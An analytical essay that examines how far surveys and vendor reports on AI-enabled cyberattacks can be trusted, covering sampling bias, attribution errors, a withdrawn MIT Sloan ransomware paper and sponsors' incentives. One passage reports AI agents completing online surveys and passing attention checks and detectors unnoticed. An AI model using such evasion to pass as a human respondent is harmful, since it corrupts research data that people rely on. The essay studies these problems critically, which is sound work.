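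Company size explains more of the gap in relative terms. CrowdStrike's figure is 78 times the one for all British businesses and about 11 times the one for large businesses, so size accounts for a factor of seven and leaves a factor of 11 unexplained. These ratios are rough, because DSIT rounds its percentages and 7% of 155 businesses is only about 11 firms. Allowing for chance alone, the true share of large businesses could be anywhere from about 4% to 12%, and CrowdStrike's figure is more than six times even the top of that range. CrowdStrike's respondents may also have come from bigger companies within the 250-plus group, but its report doesn't break that group down by size.

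Differences between countries are unlikely to explain the rest. If 7% of CrowdStrike's 100 British respondents had reported ransomware, the same rate as in DSIT's survey, 85% of the other 1,000 would have had to report it. CrowdStrike also included the public sector, which DSIT left out of its business sample, but public bodies would need an extremely high rate of attack to make much difference.

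Different definitions don't obviously explain the gap either. DSIT's definition is broad, since it counts devices "being targeted with ransomware", including attempts that defences stopped. CrowdStrike's respondents may have counted even more broadly, including any phishing email that could have led to ransomware. Among the victims in CrowdStrike's survey, 48% said they had lost access to data or systems or had them encrypted. Counting only those organisations gives 37% of the sample, still five times DSIT's figure for large businesses.

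The remaining explanations are who took part and how they answered. For selective response alone to turn a true rate of 7% into 78%, victims would have to be 47 times as likely as non-victims to take part. If the true rate were about one in three, victims would have to be about seven times as likely as non-victims to take part in CrowdStrike's survey, and about one-seventh as likely to take part in DSIT's. Florêncio and Herley warn that victims of a crime may be much more likely to answer a survey about it, or much less. CrowdStrike's survey was about ransomware, so it may have attracted victims, while a company still recovering from an attack could easily have declined a 24-minute call from Ipsos.

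DSIT's figure is the better estimate for large British businesses, although it is probably somewhat low. Ransomware is less likely to go undetected than spying or data theft, because a successful attacker normally demands money. CrowdStrike's 78% isn't a usable estimate of prevalence. Its figures on AI come from the same 1,100 people, 84% of whom reported a rise in incidents they suspected involved AI. Whatever inflated the ransomware figure may have inflated the AI figures too.

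### More phishing without more victims

DSIT supplemented its survey with 44 longer interviews. Interviewees thought that phishing had become easier for attackers and that they themselves were receiving more of it. In the survey, however, 38% of businesses had experienced phishing, which was not significantly different from the previous year and below the 42% of two years earlier.

The number of attacks can rise while the share of businesses affected stays the same. If the same 38 businesses out of 100 each receive twice as many phishing emails as last year, the number of attacks doubles and the share stays at 38%. DSIT also asked how often businesses experienced breaches or attacks, and found no change. But the highest frequency they could choose was "weekly or more", so a business that blocked ten phishing attempts a week would give the same answer as the large business that told interviewers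 it blocked over 1,000.

The interviewees could also have been mistaken. DSIT points out that better monitoring software may have made phishing more visible, especially in larger organisations, and that few organisations used their software to track attempts over time. Several interviewees mentioned recent attacks in the news. Among businesses that suffered any attack, the share that experienced only phishing also rose from 45% to 51%. A security manager in one of those businesses might well conclude that phishing was growing.

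Most interviewees assumed that attackers were using AI, for example to write phishing emails, but did not know of any attempted attack that had involved it. In the SANS survey, 45% of respondents reported confirmed AI-enabled attacks. SANS's specialists may notice signs that a small firm's manager would miss. The difference also shows how much answers about AI can depend on whether a survey reaches security specialists or ordinary businesses.

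### Unverified answers and outliers

Florêncio and Herley, who worked at Microsoft, wrote mainly about estimates of money lost to cybercrime. A few victims account for most of the losses, so a representative sample may include almost none of those victims. Researchers also usually can't check the amounts respondents report. Because a loss can't be less than zero but has no upper limit, understatements don't cancel out exaggerations.

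Scaling up to a whole population magnifies the problem. In a survey of 1,000 people meant to represent 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate, and one unverified phishing loss of $7,500 adds $1.5 billion. In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft, researchers discarded two of nearly 5,000 answers. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the total, roughly tripling it.

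False answers also distort surveys more when the crime is rare. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent a story, half of the reported victims are fictitious, and a larger sample doesn't help. Florêncio and Herley conclude that "no faith whatever can be placed" in the findings of cybercrime surveys. They cite Ryan and Jefferson's review of 14 such surveys, which was similarly critical.

Their argument about outliers applies to averages and totals of money. It matters little for percentages, because one false answer among 1,000 respondents changes a percentage by at most a tenth of a point. Habitual liars who make up 1% of respondents could not produce a result like 78%, but they could easily distort DSIT's 1%. The parts of the argument that apply to the AI surveys are selective response and the lack of any check on the answers.

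A few extreme answers can more easily distort the cost figures in those surveys. CrowdStrike reports average downtime costs of $1.7 million per ransomware incident but no median, the amount that half of the victims exceeded. Florêncio and Herley recommend discarding any loss estimate published without a median, because a mean far above the median is a sign that a few answers dominate. DSIT has stopped publishing means for this reason. In its latest survey, the median perceived cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack was £0, while the costliest 5% of cases were put at £4,000 or more each.

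DSIT's researchers also checked extreme answers against the interview recordings and changed the answers of two businesses. One had reported a high number of account takeovers that the researchers couldn't verify, so they recorded its answer as "don't know". The other was a large business whose answers had reached the questionnaire's upper limits, and they raised its figures. Deleting every outlier would have removed a real and very expensive attack from the data.

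Adam Shostack, a security writer and a colleague of the two researchers, largely agreed with them but proposed a small exception. In a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, he distinguished between surveys of what people know, such as their budget or number of employees, and surveys of what they think. He thought both could be useful. Consumer confidence, for example, is an opinion, but it has been a good predictor of spending. A commenter, evidently one of the two researchers, agreed that "surveys done right are a great tool", even if most existing ones were noise.

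A finance director can know whether the company sent money to a fraudster, but can usually only have an opinion about whether the fraudster used AI. Respondents don't always know facts about their own organisation either. In the British survey, 18% of businesses couldn't say whether they held any of three common security certifications, although Ipsos had asked for the person most responsible for security.

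Surveys also capture crimes that other records miss. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Ransomware victimisation among Australian computer users* (2021) used a survey because police data include only offences that victims report or police detect. A survey with a sound sample can show how many people were victims, whether or not they told anyone. Florêncio and Herley's objections are a reason to design such surveys carefully rather than to rely on police records instead.

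### Fabricated and AI-generated answers

The respondents discussed so far were real people, but survey data can also be fraudulent. US prosecutors in New Hampshire announced charges over fraudulent survey data from two market research companies, Op4G and Slice, in an April 2025 press release, *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*. Three defendants had admitted conspiracy by March 2026, when the same office published *Third Man Pleads Guilty*.

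According to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026), the indictment covered bogus data that Op4G sold between 2014 and 2023. One customer, the Northwestern University psychologist David Victorson, had first worked with the company more than ten years before he learned of the charges. He had used it for a government-funded study of meditation and was finishing several manuscripts when a colleague sent him the news. A marketing department that commissions one survey a year is unlikely to catch a problem that an experienced researcher can miss for that long.

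None of the six surveys of security staff names either company as its research partner. These surveys are still an attractive target for this kind of fraud, because senior security staff are hard to recruit and anyone can claim the job title on an online form. CrowdStrike's respondents rated their own knowledge of their organisation's security.

Real panel members can also have AI answer for them. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) describes AI-generated answers in two surveys on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. The researchers combined an automatic detector with their own reading because the detector gave only probabilities. Software engineers are among the groups closest to security staff that anyone has studied this way, but two surveys on one platform can't show how common the practice is.

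AI agents can operate a web browser by themselves and complete an entire questionnaire. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested agents in 270 runs, with instructions ranging from filling out the survey to doing so without being detected. Some refused on the grounds that surveys ask for personal opinions. A Perplexity agent finished one survey in 7 of 30 attempts, but each time it answered that it could not guarantee it would avoid using AI, which would have made it easy to exclude.

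Other agents are harder to catch. Survey companies use attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, to identify people who aren't reading the questions. An AI agent can pass these checks because it reads every question. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites an experiment by Westwood in which a fairly simple AI respondent got past 99.8% of standard checks.

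In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), existing detectors could recognise answers that AI had written in full and some that it had revised, but they did little better than chance when an AI agent completed the survey. A new method that looks for patterns across all of a respondent's answers raised the average detection score from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.75, the method would rate a human as more suspicious than an AI respondent in about a quarter of such pairs. Surveys about AI-enabled attacks also consist mostly of tick-box questions, which leave detectors little or no text to examine.

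AI-generated answers would probably make a survey's results more uniform. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of six language models posing as security staff with those of six real professionals. The professionals often disagreed, while the models tended towards moderate, generic answers. The team also used models to simulate eight annual SANS surveys of security operations centres from between 2017 and 2025. The models' answers stayed much the same from year to year and didn't follow the changes in the real results. Most of the models were old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may be better at imitating respondents.

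A modest number of such answers could make a trend look smaller. Suppose that AI agents complete one in five questionnaires and always agree that AI is having a significant impact. If agreement among the human respondents falls by 20 points, from 60% to 40%, the published figure falls by only 16, from 68% to 52%. Neither CrowdStrike nor Bromiley describes any check for AI-generated answers, so the extent of the problem in their surveys is unknown. The British survey is better protected because interviewers call businesses they have selected, so somebody with an AI agent can't volunteer for it. The few businesses that answered online did so through individual links after Ipsos had contacted them.

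## Whether defenders can tell that an attacker used AI

Even a randomly chosen, honest respondent can be wrong about whether an attacker used AI. The attacker knows, and the company whose model the attacker used may know, but the victim normally has to infer it from an email, a recording, some code or a network log. This judgement, the attribution of AI use, is separate from identifying the attacker. In the SANS survey, 45% of respondents reported confirmed AI-enabled attacks, but that figure is reliable only if they can make this judgement accurately.

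### What a victim can observe

Most signs of AI also have an ordinary explanation.

| What the victim sees | How AI could explain it | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A fluent, personal email | A chatbot wrote or translated it | A fluent writer, a template or a stolen email thread |
| Tidy code with long comments | A model wrote it | A careful programmer, or code copied from a tutorial |
| Hundreds of actions a minute | An AI agent is running the attack | An ordinary script |
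| A call in the finance director's voice | Voice cloning | A good impersonator or an edited recording |
| Malware that sends requests to an AI model | The model directs the malware as it runs | None for the AI, but the program may be a researcher's prototype |

The last row is the strongest evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a May report on how attackers use AI, includes the example PROMPTSPY. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), this Android malware calls Google's Gemini model while it runs, to interpret what is on the screen and decide where to tap. An analyst who takes the program apart can find those calls.

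Even then, finding AI in a malicious program doesn't show that anyone has used the program in an attack. The security company ESET thought it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware in the wild, and named it PromptLock. But academic researchers had built it as a prototype, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. The prototype ran its language model locally, so no AI company would have had a record of the prompts.

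Speed is a much weaker sign that an attacker used AI. Arghire reported in November 2026, in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, that attackers were using multi-agent frameworks, in which several AI agents share the work, to speed up the stages of an intrusion. The victim of such an attack sees a fast intrusion, but ordinary scripts have scanned networks and tried passwords at machine speed for decades.

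A lot of AI use leaves nothing for the victim to find. An attacker can have a chatbot choose targets, explain a technical manual or sort through stolen files, and none of this reaches the victim's network. SiliconANGLE describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software flaws and check that exploits worked. Someone hit by one of those exploits would see the exploit but not the prompts. The AI provider can see the prompts but usually doesn't know who was attacked.

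Victims also have little practical reason to check whether an attacker used AI. To stop an intrusion, a security team needs to know how the attacker got in and what they reached, and the answers are often the same with or without AI. In the SANS survey, 48% of respondents named behavioural detection among the most effective defences against AI threats. Bromiley explains that it works because it "watches what attackers do, not which tools they used". A company could therefore use this kind of software to stop every AI-enabled attack it faced and still not know how many there had been.

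Attackers sometimes say they use AI, but they have a commercial motive to make that claim. Black Kite's *AI and Ransomware* describes a ransomware group, TITAN AI Team, that advertises AI-driven analysis of stolen data to frighten victims and attract partners. A gang that doesn't use AI could make the same claim in a ransom note, and a victim might reasonably take it as confirmation that AI was used.

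### Google's zero-day case

The most closely argued attribution to AI in Google's May 2026 report concerns a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. A criminal group wrote a program that bypassed two-factor authentication (the second check after a password) in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The group planned to use it against many targets at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and a patch followed.

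Google's analysts had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and turn it into a working attack. SiliconANGLE reports that they based this on the code, which had a severity score the model had apparently invented, textbook formatting, detailed help menus, and explanatory comments like those in programming lessons.

A trace is strong evidence of AI use if it is common in AI-written code and rare in human-written code. The severity score is the strongest of the four traces by this standard. Security organisations publish such scores for known flaws, so no official score could have existed for this one, and a criminal writing a private tool has little reason to make one up. The other three traces are weaker evidence because many programmers write tidy, well-documented code. They also tend to occur together. A model that writes comments like a teacher's probably also formats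 its code like a textbook, so finding all three is only slightly stronger evidence than finding one.

The style of the code is evidence about who wrote the program, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a chatbot to write the program. The case that AI helped find the flaw depends more on the type of flaw. The software relied on a developer's mistaken assumption about what to trust, but the code appeared to work correctly. Conventional scanners tend to miss such errors, while advanced language models are good at spotting them. Skilled people also find them, so Google's conclusion about how the flaw was found is less certain than its conclusion about who wrote the code.

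The analysts also said the group had not used Gemini. Google is in a good position to check that, but it can't search the records of other AI companies, so the model remains unidentified in the published account.

Mistakes by the attackers probably interfered with the exploit, and Google says its discovery "may have prevented" the planned attack. The case is good evidence that criminals have used AI for a task that normally takes considerable skill. The code cannot show whether there was misuse uplift, because that depends on whether this group could have found a comparable flaw without AI.

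John Hultquist, Google Threat Intelligence Group's chief analyst, said that for every zero-day traceable to AI "there are probably many more out there". He gave no estimate of how many, but his reasoning is sound, since an attacker can hide the use of AI by deleting the comments or asking the model for plainer code. Few victims could do what Google did, because its analysts had the attackers' program to examine, whereas the typical survey respondent has a phishing email.

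### How well people recognise AI-written text and cloned voices

Most people can't reliably recognise AI-written text. In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman ran six experiments in which 4,600 participants read short self-descriptions from job, dating and home-rental profiles. The participants couldn't tell which ones AI had written. They relied on misleading cues, such as assuming that a text about family, or one with contractions, came from a human.

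Practice seems to make a great difference. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, gave 300 non-fiction articles to five such people. Their majority verdict on whether AI had generated the text was wrong for only one article. Some security analysts may be equally good, especially those who use chatbots every day. But an article gives a reader far more evidence than a three-line request to change a supplier's bank details, and few companies have five people read each suspicious email.

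For years, security training taught staff to look for bad spelling and clumsy English in phishing emails, so a well-written one now looks like the work of a machine. But some fraudsters have always written well, and a survey respondent who treats good English as proof of AI will count all of them as AI users.

Voices are somewhat easier to judge, at least in tests. In *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues played real and synthetic speech to 529 people, who spotted 73% of the fakes. Hearing examples of synthetic speech beforehand helped only slightly. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

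Participants in these experiments knew that some of the voices were fake, while an employee who answers a call from the boss has no such warning. But the employee can later ask the boss whether the call was real. If it wasn't, the caller was an impostor, and a voice good enough to fool a close colleague was probably synthetic. Victims who discover the fraud should therefore be able to identify AI use more accurately in deepfake fraud than in phishing.

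Detection software misses some AI-written text and wrongly flags some human writing. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text, and it withdrew the tool six months later because of its low accuracy. Later detectors are better, but their error rates depend on the kind of text. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that people had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors classed about 61% of the essays as AI-written. Many phishing emails also come from people writing in a second language, so detectors may wrongly flag those too.

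### Why estimates of AI-written email differ so much

Companies that filter email or train staff to recognise phishing can examine far more messages than any survey respondent, but their estimates of AI use still range from about 1% to over 80%. KnowBe4, a training company, reported that 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed between September 2024 and February 2025 showed some use of AI. Hoxhunt, a competitor, estimated that AI wrote between 0.7% and 4.7% of phishing emails in 2024. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the email security company Barracuda, estimated that by April 2025 AI generated about 51% of spam, but only about 14% of emails in which a fraudster poses as an executive or business partner.

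One team obtained the last two figures with the same approach, so the gap between them reflects the type of email. Spam goes to enormous numbers of people, and a sender may want many versions of a message to get past filters. Someone impersonating a chief executive may need only two sentences, which are easy to write without AI and give a detector very little text to analyze. The lower figure could therefore mean that these fraudsters use AI less, or that detectors miss more of their AI-written emails.

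Hoxhunt counted only emails that had got past a filter. If filters catch AI-written email more or less often than other email, the AI-written share of those emails will differ from the share of all emails sent. The companies also counted different things. Hoxhunt's figure is for emails that AI had written, whereas "some use of AI" could include a message that a person wrote and a chatbot corrected, or one that AI had only translated.

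The Barracuda team estimated its detector's false positive rate using emails sent before ChatGPT became public in November 2022. The researchers assumed that people had written nearly all of these emails, so anything the detector flagged was probably a mistake. The rate of mistakes gave a baseline for later months, though an imperfect one, because the style of human-written spam may have changed since 2022. An estimate with this baseline is still considerably better than one with no known error rate, and no survey of security staff has an equivalent. A survey could get closer by showing respondents a few emails whose origin the researchers knew and asking which ones AI had written.

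### What counts as using AI

Even a respondent who knew everything about an attack would need a definition of "AI-enabled" to classify it. Under the broadest definition, any use of AI at any stage is enough, so the label covers both an agent that breaks into a network unaided and a criminal who asks a chatbot to correct one sentence. As AI becomes part of search engines, translation tools and programming software, nearly every attack will meet this definition. SANS's list of techniques is broader still, because it includes attacks on an organisation's own AI models, and a victim of such an attack could truthfully tick a box even if the attacker used no AI.

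Labeling a group as AI-using and then counting all of its attacks also inflates the count. If a gang carries out 100 attacks and uses a chatbot in five of them, counting only those five gives a prevalence of 5%, while counting every attack by an AI-using gang gives 100%. A much-repeated statistic about ransomware used the second method.

### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) is a working paper that analyzes some 2,800 ransomware incidents. It came from the cybersecurity group at the MIT Sloan School of Management and from Safe Security, a company that Techzine reports was funding the collaboration. The paper's subtitle was *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, but its body made the narrower claim that 80.83% of recorded incidents in 2024 "were attributed to threat actors utilizing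 AI".

Siegel and colleagues listed the groups they considered to be using AI and counted all of those groups' attacks. They did not report looking for signs of AI in individual incidents. If each listed group had used AI in one of every twenty attacks, the share of AI-enabled attacks would have been about 4%, but the paper would still have reported 80.83%.

A separate problem is that the denominator counts attacks by only ten ransomware groups. The paper's total of 2,811 ransomware incidents exactly matches the number of attacks by those groups in 2024 in one of its tables, and the 2,272 attacks it links to AI are those of eight of the ten. The table also gives figures for 2023, so the calculation can be repeated for that year.

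| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by the eight groups counted as AI-enabled | 2,262 | 2,272 |
| Attacks by the other two groups, Play and Medusa | 489 | 539 |
| Total | 2,751 | 2,811 |
| Share counted as AI-enabled | 82.2% | 80.8% |

The percentage is therefore the share of ten gangs' attacks that eight of them carried out. It can change only when those eight become more or less active relative to the other two, and by this measure AI-driven ransomware declined slightly between 2023 and 2024. The table's heading labels all ten groups "AI Associated", which would make the share 100%.

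Siegel and colleagues had thin grounds for putting groups on the list. They cite one source for each of the eight groups, and only two of the sources mention AI in their titles. One is about the Akira gang, described in the title as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but the paper uses it to support a count of attacks in 2024. The other is a Check Point report on FunkSec, which accounted for 74 of the 2,272 attacks.

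Elsewhere in the paper, Siegel and colleagues treat ordinary malware behaviour as evidence of AI. They call the Clop ransomware AI-powered because it targets only valuable files. They give LockBit 3.0 as an example of autonomous decision-making because it often starts encrypting at night or on holidays, but attackers could schedule that without AI. They also describe WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as AI-powered attacks. Both spread quickly because their creators had programmed them to exploit a known flaw in Windows.

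TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He objected that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and said he knew this was untrue because he monitored many of them. Marcus Hutchins, another researcher who tracks these groups, made a similar complaint about gangs he had followed. He also pointed out that the definition seemed to cover any use of AI, and that the paper never explained how it determined who was using it.

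Hutchins added that several of the groups had disappeared before 2023. That is a fair criticism of the paper's examples, which include defunct groups such as Maze and Conti. It doesn't affect the percentage, because none of those groups is among the ten used to calculate it. The labels and the omitted gangs are more serious faults.

Beaumont also argued from incident data. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as writing that companies investigating break-ins still found the familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices at the edge of a network. This is good evidence that AI hadn't given ransomware gangs a new way in, but weaker evidence that they weren't using AI at all, since a gang can enter with a stolen password and use a chatbot afterwards.

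His conclusion that "generative AI ransomware is not a thing" is now too strong. Black Kite describes a newer operation, JADEPUFFER, in which researchers at the security company Sysdig found that AI helped carry out the technical side of the attack. This case is a counterexample to his conclusion, but it doesn't support the 80% figure.

MIT Sloan took the paper down later in 2025 and put up a note that it was being updated after recent reviews. Siegel told reporters that he and his co-authors were working on a new version as fast as they could. He said its main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was growing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. The school also rewrote an article about the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. The rewritten article doesn't mention the percentage and carries an editor's note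 that the working paper "is being updated", which was still there in May 2026. The group's newsletter for the last quarter of 2025 (Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, 2025) lists no revised version among its recent publications, and none appears to have come out since.

By then, others were repeating the claim in stronger forms. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, described attacks by groups that used AI as attacks "powered by artificial intelligence", and added that the attackers were deploying AI agents able to run whole campaigns. Safe Security's *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* said that AI was "responsible for automating over 80% of ransomware operations".

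The paper had done something similar with a figure from another company, the security firm SlashNext. It says AI-generated phishing emails increased by over 1,000% after 2022, but the SlashNext report it cites gives a figure of 1,265% for the increase in phishing emails of all kinds since the launch of ChatGPT. Security staff read this sort of material at work. Someone who believes AI is behind most ransomware will probably suspect it in the next attack on their own company, and may then say so in a survey.

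### Correcting a survey for mistaken attributions

If researchers knew how often respondents made each kind of mistake, they could correct the result. Some respondents who report an AI-enabled attack have had one, and others are mistaken, so

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that respondents report, and the false-positive rate is the share of other cases that they wrongly report. Solving for the true rate gives

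true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, when a medical test is imperfect. SANS's survey counts organisations, so a false positive here is an organisation that reports a confirmed AI-enabled attack without having had one. Nobody has measured either error rate for security staff. The inputs below are illustrative and show what SANS's 45% would mean under different assumptions.

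| False-positive rate | True rate if sensitivity is 0.9 | True rate if sensitivity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 50% |

The false-positive rate could reach 0.4 even for attacks that respondents called confirmed, because an organisation that examines many attacks has many chances to be wrong. If its staff mistakenly see AI in 1% of attacks that didn't involve it, and the mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one mistake is about 10% after 10 attacks, 30% after 35 and 40% after 50. Staff with this 1% error rate could therefore produce any of the three rows in the table, depending on how many attacks they examine. A strict standard for confirmation would lower the error rate, but SANS's report doesn't define one.

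Repeated attacks raise sensitivity in the same way. Staff who recognise only one in five AI-enabled attacks will still recognise at least one about 89% of the time if they face ten. With enough attacks, nearly every organisation will answer yes whether or not it has faced AI, so the answer becomes uninformative. Surveys would avoid much of this problem by asking what share of last month's incidents involved AI and what evidence respondents have for that.

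Without information about the error rates, a reported 45% is compatible with any true rate. The survey would produce that figure if no organisation had faced an AI-enabled attack and 45% mistakenly thought they had, or if every organisation had faced one and 45% had noticed. Correcting for these errors also widens the margin of error. A random sample of 536 people would have a margin of about 4 points on the reported 45%. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.4, the corrected rate would be 10%, with a margin of about 8 points.

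Security teams rarely measure such error rates even for their own tools. In the SANS survey, 25% of respondents said they tracked the share of real threats their AI systems caught, and 17% tracked false positives as a formal metric.

For rare events, survey errors mostly inflate the estimate. David Hemenway, a public health researcher at Harvard, explained why in *Survey Research and Self-Defense Gun Use* (1997), a critique of a survey that had estimated about 2.5 million defensive gun uses a year in the United States. When hardly anyone has experienced something, far more respondents can wrongly report it than can wrongly deny it. Hemenway's best-known example is a 1994 opinion poll in which 10% of Americans said they had seen a spacecraft from another planet. Of those, 6% said they had been in contact with aliens, which scales up to more than a million people.

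Hemenway's argument applies best to the rarest kinds of AI-enabled attack, such as a break-in that an AI agent carried out by itself. If 1% of organisations had suffered one, a survey with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 would report about 6%. The argument applies much less to AI-written phishing, which has probably reached most organisations. If the true rate were 90%, a survey with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 would report only 46%, about half the true rate.

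The most convincing AI-generated content is the hardest to recognise, so the cases that victims identify are likely to be the clumsy ones. A company might notice a cloned voice that stumbles over a name, but never learn that a chatbot wrote a convincing email that appeared to come from a supplier. Security staff who judge AI-enabled attacks by the ones they have recognised could therefore underestimate how well the others work.

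## Commercial incentives

The sponsors of all six main surveys sell security products, services or advice, so they stand to gain if the results worry readers. A sponsor chooses the survey's subject and decides which answers to publish, so it can report every percentage correctly and still give readers a stronger impression of AI's role than the respondents had.

### From the questionnaire to the product

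In May 2026 the Ponemon Institute went back to the breached organisations in IBM's study and asked about their spending plans. IBM (2026) reported that 85% planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in cyberattacks, compared with 64% who planned to after their own breach. That result is obviously useful to a seller of security products, but it contains no information about attackers. The comparison is also uneven because only 456 of the original 602 organisations answered the follow-up. If the other 146 had no such plans, the share would fall from 85% to 64%.

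Sponsors can influence the wording too, and CyberEdge's sponsors helped to develop its questionnaire. CrowdStrike's *76 Percent of Organizations Struggle to Match the Speed of AI-Powered Attacks* (2025), the press release for its ransomware survey, pairs the 76% in its title with the 89% who considered AI-powered protection essential to closing the gap. Respondents can call a product essential without having to choose it over another. SANS asked practitioners to pick the three defences that had worked best against AI threats, and only 23% chose AI-specific controls, fewer than the 29% who chose signature-based detection, an older method that matches files against known malware. In CrowdStrike's survey, 85% said that traditional detection was becoming obsolete. The questions differ and both sets of answers could be honest, but someone who read only the SANS survey might plan a very different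 budget from someone who read only CrowdStrike's.

The choice of panel can also serve the sponsor. CrowdStrike surveyed organisations with at least 250 employees, which are more likely to be customers than smaller ones. This is sensible market research, but it is misleading to present the results as facts about organisations in general, as the release's title did.

CrowdStrike put the 76% in the headline. The same release contains a lower figure on nearly the same subject, with almost 50% fearing that they couldn't detect or respond as fast as AI-driven attacks could unfold. Picking the highest of several results exaggerates only a little if they differ by chance. If 1,100 randomly chosen people answered 20 questions and the true share were 70% for each, the highest result would typically be about 73%. A sponsor can exaggerate far more by choosing among differently worded questions, since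 the results on AI in CrowdStrike's release range from 48% to 89%.

CrowdStrike followed its results with a description of its Agentic Security Platform. IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) credited AI and automation with saving an average of $1.93 million per breach, and listed IBM's data security software underneath. That figure has the same weakness as IBM's estimate of what AI-enabled breaches cost, because companies that use a lot of security AI may also have larger security teams or better backups. The SANS Institute, which sells courses, recommended training. Because each organization promoted the kind of product it sells, its recommendation is poor evidence about the threat.

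A vendor can cite opposite results as reasons to spend more on security. IBM presented a 12% rise in the global average cost of a breach as a reason to adopt AI defences. When the UK average fell from £3.29 million to £3.13 million, IBM took this as a sign that investment in security was helping. Either interpretation might be correct, but it is hard to think of a change in the average that would have counted against spending more.

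### IBM's one in four

According to IBM's global release, one in four malicious breaches involved AI. Malicious attacks caused 55% of the breaches in the study, and human error and IT failures caused the rest (Underhill, 2026, *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*). AI was therefore involved in about 14% of all the breaches, or roughly 83 of 602.

IBM's UK release gives the figure as "more than one in four organisations globally", which would mean at least 150 of the 602. It also changes "AI-enabled" to "AI-generated", which suggests that AI produced the attack rather than helped with it. Underhill gives the base as organisations that had experienced a malicious attack, which is probably what IBM meant.

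Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reported that attackers used AI in one in four data breaches, omitting the word "malicious." It also reported that the global average cost of a breach had risen from $4.99 million to $6 million, but $4.99 million was the new average and $6 million was the average for AI-enabled breaches alone. The average had risen by 12%, rather than the 20% implied by the magazine's figures.

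The 56% growth in AI's share, from 16% to 25%, is less certain than it looks, because the base of the earlier figure is unclear. ITPro's *AI breaches aren't just a scare story any more* quotes IBM's 2025 report as finding AI in 16% of "data breaches", with no mention of malicious ones. Malicious attacks made up 51% of breaches that year, according to FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge*. The trend in AI's share of all breaches depends on what the 16% measured:

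| What the 16% measured | AI's share of all breaches, 2025 report | AI's share of all breaches, 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious breaches | 8% | 14% |
| Share of all breaches | 16% | 14% |

IBM probably calculated AI's share as a percentage of malicious breaches in both years. If so, the increase is real and the earlier report was loosely worded; otherwise, AI's share fell.

### Verizon's 31%

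Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, publishes the yearly Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). In the 2026 edition, 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw. For the first time in the report's 19 years, this was a more common way in than stolen login details.

That measurement has nothing to do with AI. But in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon wrote that these breaches happened "in an AI world". It also mentioned in the same sentence as the result that "AI-detected vulnerabilities are in the news".

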